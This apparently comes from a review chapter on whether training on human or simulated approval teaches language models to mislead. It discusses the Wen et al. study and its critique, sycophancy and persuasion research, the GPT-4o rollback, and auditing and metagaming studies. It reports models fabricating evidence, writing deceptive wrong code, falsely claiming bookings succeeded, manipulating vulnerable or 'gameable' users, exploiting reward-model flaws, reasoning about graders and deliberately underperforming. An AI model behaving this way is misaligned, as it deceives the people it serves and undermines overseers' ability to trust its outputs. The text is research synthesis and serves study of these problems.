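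This concern also applies to debate, because two copies of a model may share a misconception that neither will point out. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, one of the two answers was always correct, so one debater always argued for the truth, but in real disputes both sides may be wrong.

Kirchner and colleagues found some evidence that similarity between the verifier and the prover is a problem. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool in later rounds, and the prover's solutions were hard to check. They suspect that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, but they could not rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused the result. A verifier with only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power also failed, perhaps because it was too weak to check the solutions. The best verifier in these experiments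 was much weaker than the prover but stronger than this one.

Each new judge also gives the policy something new to exploit, even when that judge is Lean. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that AI agents are very effective at finding flaws in software, including Lean's kernel, where a flaw could let a false proof through. Lean's developers responded by adding four more kernels, so that a false proof would have to exploit a flaw in every one of them. An AI model wrote one of these, con-leche, under close human supervision and proved that its checking method is consistent. Mathematicians used con-leche in November 2026 to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Con-leche's creator, Joachim Breitner, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a flaw in Lean without being asked.

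Developers can repair a proof checker more easily than they can correct a human bias. Once they find a flaw, they can fix it everywhere and recheck old proofs. The checker con-leche, for example, can check Lean's entire standard mathematics library in about 100 seconds. Separately written checkers are also less likely to share a flaw than AI judges that learned from similar data.

As the kernels improve, the theorem's statement becomes the easiest place for an error to go unnoticed. The AI company Axiom recently announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. To be sure that the code states the right theorem, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena reports that its author has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions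 of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list. For now, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

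## Does training on human ratings teach models to mislead?

Most of the work that people rate can't be verified with a proof checker. If training on those ratings teaches models to mislead, people should find wrong outputs harder to catch after training. Wen and colleagues tested this prediction with human evaluators and reported that it held in a 2025 paper at ICLR, a machine learning conference. In December 2025, three other researchers described faults in the paper's training setup that make the result much harder to interpret.

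### The experiment

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers. The reading task used the QuALITY dataset, whose passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A model received a question about a passage, along with two possible answers, and had to pick one and argue for it. In the programming task, which used the APPS dataset, the model had to write a Python program. The program counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem, and problems had 34 tests on average.

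The models had about 7 billion parameters. The team first trained them to imitate example answers and programs, then applied reinforcement learning in three separate setups, each with its own reward:

- Reading, general reward: a reward model trained on 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt and choose the better of two models' answers.
- Reading, task-specific reward: a reward model trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments, collected in the debate experiments by Khan and colleagues.
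- Programming: 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise.

The programming reward uses two tests to imitate how people check code. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated with their verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. True correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49.

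The researchers then hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the reading answers, and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. They had turned away applicants who did badly in a trial round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. The reading evaluators had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

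### What the evaluators accepted

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase reflects more convincing errors, not a change in which problems the model failed.

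The error rates also show how little approval came to mean. About half of the reading answers were correct, and in that case

share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted = 1 − 2 × error rate

With training, this difference fell from about 18 points to about 4 in the general setup, and from about 14 to about −17 in the task-specific one. In the task-specific setup, evaluators had become more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one, so their approval was evidence that an answer was wrong.

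Carelessness doesn't explain the rise in error rates. The reading evaluators used their full three minutes for both models, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71% of the evaluators in the task-specific setup, 76% in the general one and 90% in programming. The programming study had only ten students, though, and its increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

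As a control, the researchers trained models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. The reading model's arguments were mostly unconvincing, since it had not been rewarded for persuading anyone. The flawed rewards therefore made the errors convincing, not reinforcement learning itself.

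### How the wrong outputs changed

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence. The untrained version's inventions were often irrelevant or nonsensical, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained version stuck to its answer and supported it with plausible material. On a question about funding open-access journals, it defended the wrong answer with supposed quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained version also quoted real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even evaluators who checked the quotations.

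The trained programming model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. The untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. On one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, yet evaluators could easily find its mistake because the code was clearly organized. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators stopped trying to read the code and relied on tests. These programs also contained fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

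Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people write. A simpler possible explanation is that rewarding a policy for passing two easy tests teaches it to write programs that pass easy tests, which are the kind people write under time pressure. This wouldn't require the policy to represent a person. The experiment compared models before and after training but did not vary how well they could predict their evaluators, so it doesn't directly test whether a better model of the evaluator makes the problem worse.

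The team also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. Other researchers had used a probe to detect a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. Given one flawed and one sound program from the sleeper agent, that probe could tell them apart 99.3% of the time. On the model trained with RLHF, even an improved version did little better than guessing. A probe can detect only what a model represents, and a sleeper agent has to represent whether the trigger is present. A model that has only learned habits that win approval may have no internal signal that separates its wrong programs from its right ones. The probe's failure is therefore a reason to doubt this detection method, but it isn't evidence that the model represented its programs as wrong.

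### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found the faults while preparing to extend the experiment to AI feedback, and reported them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They ran the original code for the reading task with the general reward model. As in the original paper, the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The original team's published starting model already chose B on 88.5% of questions.

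The cause appeared to be in the code that prepared the stories. During reinforcement learning, the code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to determine the right answer. It was not enough for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples.

The reward models were not given the stories. Each one received only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. The task-specific reward model was also trained on examples without stories. A table in the original paper's appendix omits the story from that model's inputs, but the paper doesn't discuss the omission.

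A policy in this position can gain little reward by being honest. It usually can't work out the answer, and it can't admit ignorance because the format requires it to pick an answer and defend it. Almost the only way left to earn more reward is to improve the argument. The evaluators could at least look up a quotation in the passage, which the reward model couldn't do. Wen's team distinguished three rewards, and much of the error in this experiment was a difference between two of them, the training reward and the human rating. The tricks the policy learned from that error then worked on people too.

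### What changed with the full stories

Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model after making three changes. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama-3.1-8B, which can read much longer texts. They rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before choosing an answer and the reward model judged it much as Khan's judges had. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased.

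To separate the effects, they kept the new model and prompts but went back to the shortened stories and the reward model that couldn't see them. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the stories. But the reward hacking, which they defined as accuracy falling while the reward rose, disappeared even though the information was still missing. This contradicts their claim in the summary that the missing information was entirely responsible for the hacking. The older model or its prompts must also have contributed, but they did not test those two separately.

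Steady accuracy also doesn't mean that a policy has stopped misleading people. In the original experiment, correctness hardly changed, but people accepted more of the wrong answers, which was the evidence of misleading. The rerun had no human evaluators, so we don't know how convincing its wrong answers were.

Still, a rise to 72% accuracy would make a large difference even if they were just as convincing. Take the original false positive rates for the general reward, and suppose that half of the answers were correct both before and after the original training:

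| Model | Wrong answers | Share of them accepted | Accepted errors, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 50% | 46.7% | 23% |
| After the original training | 50% | 70.2% | 35% |
| After training with full stories, if errors were equally convincing | 28% | 70.2% | 20% |

With full stories, evaluators would have to accept more than 83% of the wrong answers for training to increase the number of errors they accept.

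The critics reran only one of the three setups. They did not repeat the training with the task-specific reward model, although they expect the same problem there, and they did not retrain the programming model. Each run needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days, and they had a small academic budget. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the human study with full stories.

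These objections apply less to the programming result. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the model toward dense code that is hard to read. However, the reward came from running the programs, so it didn't lack information in the way the reading rewards did. The critics would be somewhat surprised if the shortening explained most of the programming effect. The programming evidence has other weaknesses, because it rests on ten evaluators and its reward was a rule the researchers wrote to imitate people's checks, not a reward model trained on human ratings.

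### The reply, and what is left

The original team answered in a statement published with the first version of the critique. They say they designed the reward to be flawed, to test whether flawed supervision would lead a model to mislead people. They never instructed the model to deceive anyone, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document, and point out that Khan's judges couldn't read the stories either. They add that shortened inputs are common in widely used training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They accept that intention is a matter of degree, but still describe the effect as unintended.

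The reply is reasonable about intention. A developer can choose a weak reward without wanting a deceptive model, and tricks that nobody had designed fooled the people in the study. The comparison with Khan's judges is weaker. Those judges saw which quotations a program had matched to the story, and in debates they also read an opponent's objections. Without such help, an invented quotation is as persuasive as a real one. The argument about flawed supervision also covers only the reward model. The shortened stories took information away from the policy, which is a different problem from having a supervisor who can't check its work.

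The original claims therefore fare differently:

| Claim | Standing after the critique |
|---|---|
| The trained models' wrong outputs fooled people more often | Stands for the models tested; no one has contradicted the human data |
| RLHF did not make the reading model more accurate | True of the original setup, but accuracy rose by 23 points with full stories, a newer model and new prompts |
| The effect arises in a standard RLHF pipeline | Unsupported for reading; undecided for programming |
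| Effects of this size would occur in commercial training | Unsupported; the critics think the reported effects are probably much too large |
| A probe that catches deliberately trained deception can miss errors that RLHF makes convincing | Stands for the method and models tested |
| Optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead | Accepted by both sides |

The dispute is part of a wider debate about standards of evidence. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which Fluri co-wrote, argues that vague concepts, fragile datasets and weak tests of causation have led researchers to read too much into models' behavior. Its examples include studies of deception and sycophancy.

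### What raters prefer

A faithful reward model can teach harmful behavior only if people's ratings sometimes favor wrong answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) showed that they sometimes do. Five AI assistants of the time were consistently sycophantic on four kinds of writing task. In existing comparison data, an answer was more likely to win if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a convincingly written sycophantic answer above a correct one, and selecting outputs by a reward model's score sometimes made them less truthful.

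Wen and colleagues point out that in the tests with people, the model that wrote the convincing answers was told to deceive. The tests therefore show that such answers exist and can win people's approval, but not that ordinary training would lead a model to write them.

More recent work suggests that human raters do prefer agreement, but not consistently. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines three collections of human comparisons, including Chatbot Arena, the source of the general reward in the disputed experiment. It accounts for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest preferences for validation often came where agreement was appropriate. Counting every agreeable answer as flattery would therefore exaggerate the problem. The paper also cites work by Cheng and colleagues,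 who found that preferred answers in four datasets were only slightly more sycophantic than rejected ones.

A slight preference can still have a noticeable effect because training amplifies it. Shapira and colleagues compared a model trained with RLHF to a version trained only on example answers. The RLHF version agreed with users' mistaken beliefs on more of the test questions.

### Models that have the facts

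*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied models that could often determine the right answer, unlike the policy in the disputed reading experiment, which usually couldn't. The models were shopping chatbots from the same researchers' work on hindsight feedback, trained on customers' immediate satisfaction. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to whether it is true.

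The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios. Depending on the version, the chatbot's product information showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it lacked the feature, or had no entry for the feature. Another model then recorded what the chatbot claimed. The table gives the results for a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B.

| Chatbot's information about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before RLHF | After RLHF |
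|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Missing information can't explain the last row, where the chatbot had the correct fact in its input and contradicted it about two thirds of the time. The middle row gives some support to the critics' suspicion that ignorance encourages bluffing, since false reassurance rose even more when the chatbot had no relevant information.

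To check whether training had damaged the model's knowledge, Liang and colleagues put the same facts to it as multiple-choice questions and treated the probability it gave to each answer as its belief. They then calculated

indifference to truth = 1 − |correlation between beliefs and claims|

A score of 0 means that claims follow beliefs perfectly (or reverse them perfectly, as a consistent liar's would), and 1 means that the two are unrelated. The score rose by about 0.29 after RLHF. The model's beliefs still largely matched the facts, but its claims to customers depended on those beliefs much less. As in the diamond vault example, the model had latent knowledge that it no longer reported in its answers.

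Satisfaction and misleading language both rose with training. Afterward, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating. The researchers report a 58% increase in paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, and a 56% increase in claims without evidence. Paltering also became more harmful. Each customer's purchase was scored from −1 to 1, and paltering was associated with a score 0.49 points lower before training and 0.89 points lower after it, with the other kinds of misleading language held constant. A plausible reason is that a customer who checks a true statement finds nothing wrong with it.

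The effects were much smaller outside the shop. On a new set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of AI assistant, each form of misleading language rose by 8 to 10%, and on political questions by 4 to 10%. Deciding what counts as misleading requires judgment. The researchers used an AI model to label the responses. Its labels matched the majority view of human raters 70 to 90% of the time, but those raters often disagreed with one another.

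The larger caveat is that the training ratings came from simulated customers who couldn't check the chatbot's claims. This setup resembles a real shop, where the seller knows more than the buyer, but it is close to a worst case for RLHF. A paid annotator with the product table on screen could have given the false claims lower ratings.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from rewarding persuasion directly. A small language model plays the prosecutor in criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. It has a list of the evidence and three turns to persuade a juror, played by another model. Its reward depends almost entirely on how far the juror's belief in guilt rises. When the juror's belief began at 10%, the smallest model raised it to about 59% on average before training and 96%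 after. The number of claims it invented also rose from about one per trial to more than six.

The prosecutor used false information in 73% of trials when it trained against a neutral juror, and in nearly all trials when it trained against the stubborn one. A judge who is harder to persuade but no better at checking claims may receive more fabrications.

The prosecutor model did not recognize some of these inventions as false. Wei and colleagues took fabricated claims out of its arguments and asked it whether each was an accurate fact about the case. As training went on, the fabrications became more obvious, but the model got worse at recognizing them. It did worse still when answering as the prosecutor. The shopping chatbot's beliefs, by contrast, stayed mostly accurate. Training for approval can therefore lead a model to claim things it doesn't believe, and it can also make the model worse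 at telling what is true. Teaching the prosecutor to detect fabrications did not reliably make it more honest. Wei's team got the best results by combining instructions about acceptable tactics, a few honest demonstrations and a penalty for misleading ones.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it days later. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on April 29, the company had relied too much on short-term feedback, and the model's answers became "overly supportive but disingenuous". ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

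*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), a longer account published three days later, describes a model that validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

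OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The new model did well on automated tests, but none measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The trial was a poor check on the training because both relied on users' judgment, and users who reward flattery with a thumbs-up during training will probably also prefer the flattering model in a trial.

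OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. Wen's team had warned that developers might not notice when a model learns to mislead people, since it could mislead them too. OpenAI did notice, but only after the model had reached the public. Flattery is fairly easy to recognize in other people's conversations, but a subtle error in a program may fool everyone who reads it.

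This is the clearest evidence that the problem has occurred in a commercial product, but it isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and did not publish a test of the thumbs-up reward alone.

### Paid annotators and users

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for users' feedback has led production systems to mislead people. Carroll had already studied this danger with Williams and others. Their doubts are about standard RLHF, which they say relies on annotators. Annotators are usually paid, follow instructions and rate answers to other people's questions, whereas users rate answers to their own questions, often in passing, and may have strong feelings about the result.

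The disputed experiment is a mixed case. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, who write their own prompts, cast the votes behind its general reward, while the people who judged the answers at the end were paid and earned more for being right. So paying evaluators and rewarding accuracy did not protect them from convincing errors, at least when they had only a few minutes.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Raters tend to favor answers they agree with, and someone who writes a mistaken belief into a prompt usually holds it, while an independent annotator may not. For illustration, suppose that people who hold the belief prefer the answer that agrees with it 90% of the time, that everyone else prefers that answer 40% of the time, and that 30% of independent annotators hold the belief. Independent annotators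 then prefer the agreeing answer 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55% of the time, compared with 90% for prompt writers who hold the belief.

If the starting model endorses the mistake in 30% of its answers, the reweighting rule that Shapira's group uses, with β = 1, raises this to 34% for the annotators' ratings and 79% for the users'. Their paper doesn't test the conjecture. If the conjecture is right, the source of the ratings also matters because a policy trained on users' ratings can learn to infer its evaluator's beliefs from the prompt. A prompt often reveals what the user who wrote it believes, but much less about an annotator who didn't write it.

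## Do models adapt their answers to whoever is judging?

A model can learn to mislead people without knowing anything about them, as the simulated robot hand did through trial and error. To test whether a model also uses knowledge of its judge, researchers can keep the task the same and change either the judge or what the model believes about the judge. If the answers change, the model is using that knowledge. The knowledge may be about one person (such as a user's politics), people in general, or the grading process (such as what an automatic grader checks).

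### Users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked with users played by another language model. The best-rated conversations became examples to imitate and the worst-rated became examples to avoid. There were four tasks:

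- Therapy talk: the user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes a chatbot that supports the idea.
- Booking: the chatbot tries to book a flight or a restaurant table, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error.
- Advice: the user is unsure about a harmful action, such as skipping essential medicine, and gives better ratings later in the conversation after going ahead with it.
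- Politics: the user's question reveals an opinion, and the user likes agreement.

When every user gave ratings like these, the model learned harmful behavior within a few rounds, despite its initial safety training. For example, it encouraged drug use and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

Most people who ask for help with an addiction would not reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version of therapy talk in which only some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. The model could see a short memory of each user, which included traits such as gullibility or independence. It learned to give harmful answers to gameable users and sensible advice to everyone else, even when only 2% of users were gameable, the smallest share for which the researchers reported the effect. In two test conversations, Mateo, a chef,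 asked for help with anger at work and at home. When the memory described Mateo as independent, the model suggested looking for the causes of the anger, but when it described Mateo as gullible, the model blamed Mateo's staff and family and recommended dominating them.

Some made-up approval rates show why the model needs to tell users apart:

| Strategy | Approval from ordinary users (98%) | Approval from gameable users (2%) | Overall approval |
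|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
| Harmful advice for everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Harmful advice for gameable users only | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

A model that can't tell users apart gets the most approval by being honest with everyone. Harmful advice raises approval only if the model can aim it at the gameable users who reward it. Overall approval then rises by just 1.4 points, which a developer might easily overlook. Spot checks may not help much either, because if 2% of users are gameable, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of them. In the experiment, the model trained with 2% gameable users did no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

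In follow-up experiments where half of the users were gameable, the model could also identify them without the memory, using subtle differences in their first messages, or their second message if the first contained no clues. This was somewhat harder in some of the setups.

The model could have learned all this by trial and error, with training teaching it that flattery works on users with certain traits. Williams and colleagues let some models reason in a private scratchpad and found a few passages that looked like deliberate manipulation. More often, the reasoning justified whatever training had rewarded. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to use information about its judge, but not that the model works out how to get that judge's approval.

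### Remedies that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. In therapy conversations, this did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. The added examples did improve the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model had become safer.

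They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. None of the four versions of this filter worked well on every task. In the booking task, filtering stopped the trained model from falsely claiming success, but it then learned to talk users out of booking. One user wanted a pass for a film festival and mentioned that reading subtitles might be tiring. When the booking tool failed, the trained model agreed about the subtitles and suggested watching a trailer before buying anything. GPT-4o-mini could detect false claims about a booking, but it often missed this kind of discouragement.

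All of these users were simulated, and real ones might behave differently. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators on average.

### Customers who mention a weakness

More recent models can exploit personal information without practice on that person. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) studied chatbots that advise a company's customers. Each of 15 models first chose between two options, then received a hidden instruction to promote the one it had not chosen. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts without the instruction, but once instructed, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money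 as the reason.

To isolate the effect of the personal detail, Jiang and colleagues paired each such message with one that stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." They then calculated

targeting = rise in exploitation for vulnerable customers − rise in exploitation for the matched customers

where each rise is the change in how often the model used the customer's situation to push an option once it had the hidden goal. In nine open models with a plain instruction, targeting was 10.4 percentage points for financial strain and 6.7 points for distress. It was about zero for customers who had nobody to talk to, and −3.4 points for customers who said they didn't understand such things.

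Of the 15 models, 14 pursued the hidden goal, and 12 used distress or financial strain to do it. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of its replies, so capable models don't have to behave this way. The customers were scripted, so the experiment can't show whether the appeals would have worked on real people. The goal also came from the company, not from a wish for approval.

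### Knowing the listener and knowing how to persuade

Persuasion experiments compare how much it helps to know a particular listener with how much it helps to be persuasive in general. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers then measured how far participants moved toward their opponent's side. The table compares each kind of opponent with a human opponent who received none of this information.

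| Opponent | Had personal information | Change in the odds of greater agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Yes | −15.7% (not significant) |
| GPT-4 | No | +21.9% (not significant) |
| GPT-4 | Yes | +81.2% |

The 81.2% figure reflects both replacing a human with GPT-4 and adding personal information. Comparing the two GPT-4 conditions gives the effect of the information alone, an increase of about 49% (1.812 ÷ 1.219 = 1.49). Salvi and colleagues (2026), in an *Author Correction* published in September, give p = 0.07 and a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% for this increase, so the experiment is compatible with either no benefit from personal information or a large one. The original paper reported the difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04) because of a calculation error. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) mistakenly cites 81.2% as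 the advantage over a persuader without personal data.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found a small but clear benefit. In it, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a statement on a percentage scale before and after the conversation.

| Change to the model | Extra shift in opinion | Effect on accuracy |
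|---|---|---|
| Personal information about the listener | 0.43 points | Not reported separately |
| Ten times as much computing in initial training | 1.59 points | Larger models were more accurate if later training was the same |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 points | Fell from 78% to 62% of claims for one version of GPT-4o |
| Reward model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 points | Fell by 2.2 points |
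| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 points | Fell by 12.5 points |

The personal information included participants' initial opinions and their reasons. Some methods also used nine facts about each participant, such as age and party affiliation. No method of using this information added more than one point.

Of the methods in the table, the reward model comes closest to a model of people in general. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change a listener's mind, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies. With open models, this added more than five times as much persuasion as personal information did. With commercial models that their developers had already trained extensively, it added only 0.63 points on average, not much more than personal information did. The researchers suggest those models'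 candidate replies may have been too similar for the choice to matter much.

The changes to prompts and later training that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. With the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. Persuasiveness rose with the number of claims, true or false, but falsehood itself didn't seem to help. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive. A model can therefore become less truthful just by learning that people respond to a lot of evidence, without knowing which falsehoods they would believe.

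Other studies of personalization disagree with one another. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles were more influential than generic ones. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), tailored appeals raised more donations than generic ones in one experiment but not the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones, so a mistaken model of the listener can be worse than none. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites large studies in which targeting added little to a strong generic prompt.

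### Why small average effects can mislead

A small average effect can include a large effect on a few people, so the small effect of personal information in persuasion experiments may be consistent with the results from Williams's team. If personal information shifted 2% of listeners by 20 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average shift would be 0.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues measured about that average, but it doesn't show whether the effect was concentrated in a few people.

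The persuasion experiments also fixed the conclusion in advance, so the model could use what it knew about the listener only to argue for it. An approval-seeking model can change the conclusion, and agreeing with people is much easier than changing their minds. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models chose which side to defend, and they switched sides much more often when the prompt described a judge who opposed their original choice. The prompt had told them to convince the judge in order to win, which gave them a reason to switch. Persuasion experiments therefore probably understate how much modeling an individual judge helps a system that can tell each judge something different.

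### Exploiting errors that training never rewarded

A model that exploits an error it has never been rewarded for exploiting can't have learned to do so by trial and error. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built such a model at Anthropic for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and marking down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up articles, memos and research papers that described these errors as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, using example answers and a simulated reward model that had those flaws.

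The model went on to exploit the other five errors as well. Training had never rewarded it for these, and the researchers had removed examples where they could have come up. Further tests showed that the model needed both the knowledge and the rewards:

| Read documents about the errors | Trained to exploit 47 of them | Exploited the five held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | About as often as the original model |
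| No | Yes | Much less than with both |
| Yes | Yes | Much more often than the original model |

The model could also use information it had only just received. The researchers gave it several news articles, including one about reward models favoring unnecessary code blocks, then asked it about a different article, about solar panels. The trained model sometimes put its answer in a code block. It followed the reported preferences of reward models more often than those of other judges, such as mathematicians, so it had not simply become more suggestible.

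This result makes Turner's point that training can reinforce a lie only if the model tells it less reassuring. Rewarding the model for exploiting some errors made it exploit others that it only knew about. A developer who fixes the errors that appear in training may therefore still leave the model with a tendency to look for more.

However, Marks and colleagues deliberately installed this objective to create a model with a known fault for practicing audits. They gave it explicit descriptions of the errors, which a model would usually have to work out for itself, and rewarded it for exploiting nearly all of them. They also trained it to hide this. The experiment shows that a model can generalize in this way, but not how often ordinary training would produce such a model. It also concerns a model's knowledge of reward models rather than of people.

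Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the training data found the cause, one of them in 90 minutes. The fourth could only talk to the model and didn't find it. Real audits may be harder, because the training data may not contain documents that explicitly describe what the model is exploiting.

### Reasoning about grades

Some models have begun to reason about graders without anyone teaching them to. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, call this metagaming, after players of tabletop games who choose their moves using knowledge from outside the story. A model is metagaming when it reasons about how someone might grade or monitor it and the task doesn't supply that information. Their study for OpenAI examined versions of the company's o3 model taken during reinforcement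 learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training.

They measured how often such reasoning appeared in the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had not included such tests. Metagaming in the broader sense rose both on these tests and on difficult engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because in one test metagaming became steadily more common while the length of the reasoning barely changed.

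Incentives also made a difference. In another test, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would stop OpenAI from deploying it. As training went on, the model reasoned more in this test about being evaluated. It showed no such increase in a reversed version, where scoring below the threshold would stop deployment.

It is hard to infer a motive from any of this. A model may think about hidden tests and then behave well or badly, and it may be wrong about what the tests reward. In one scenario, the model considered more and more things that might earn reward, but its rate of misbehavior ended about the same as it began. When it did misbehave, Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell why from its chain of thought. They also warn that it may be impossible to tell whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

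A drop in metagaming is equally hard to interpret. In a test where the model could falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between the end of this training stage and the release of o3, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have become more honest, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. In the test about deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use, where reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies.

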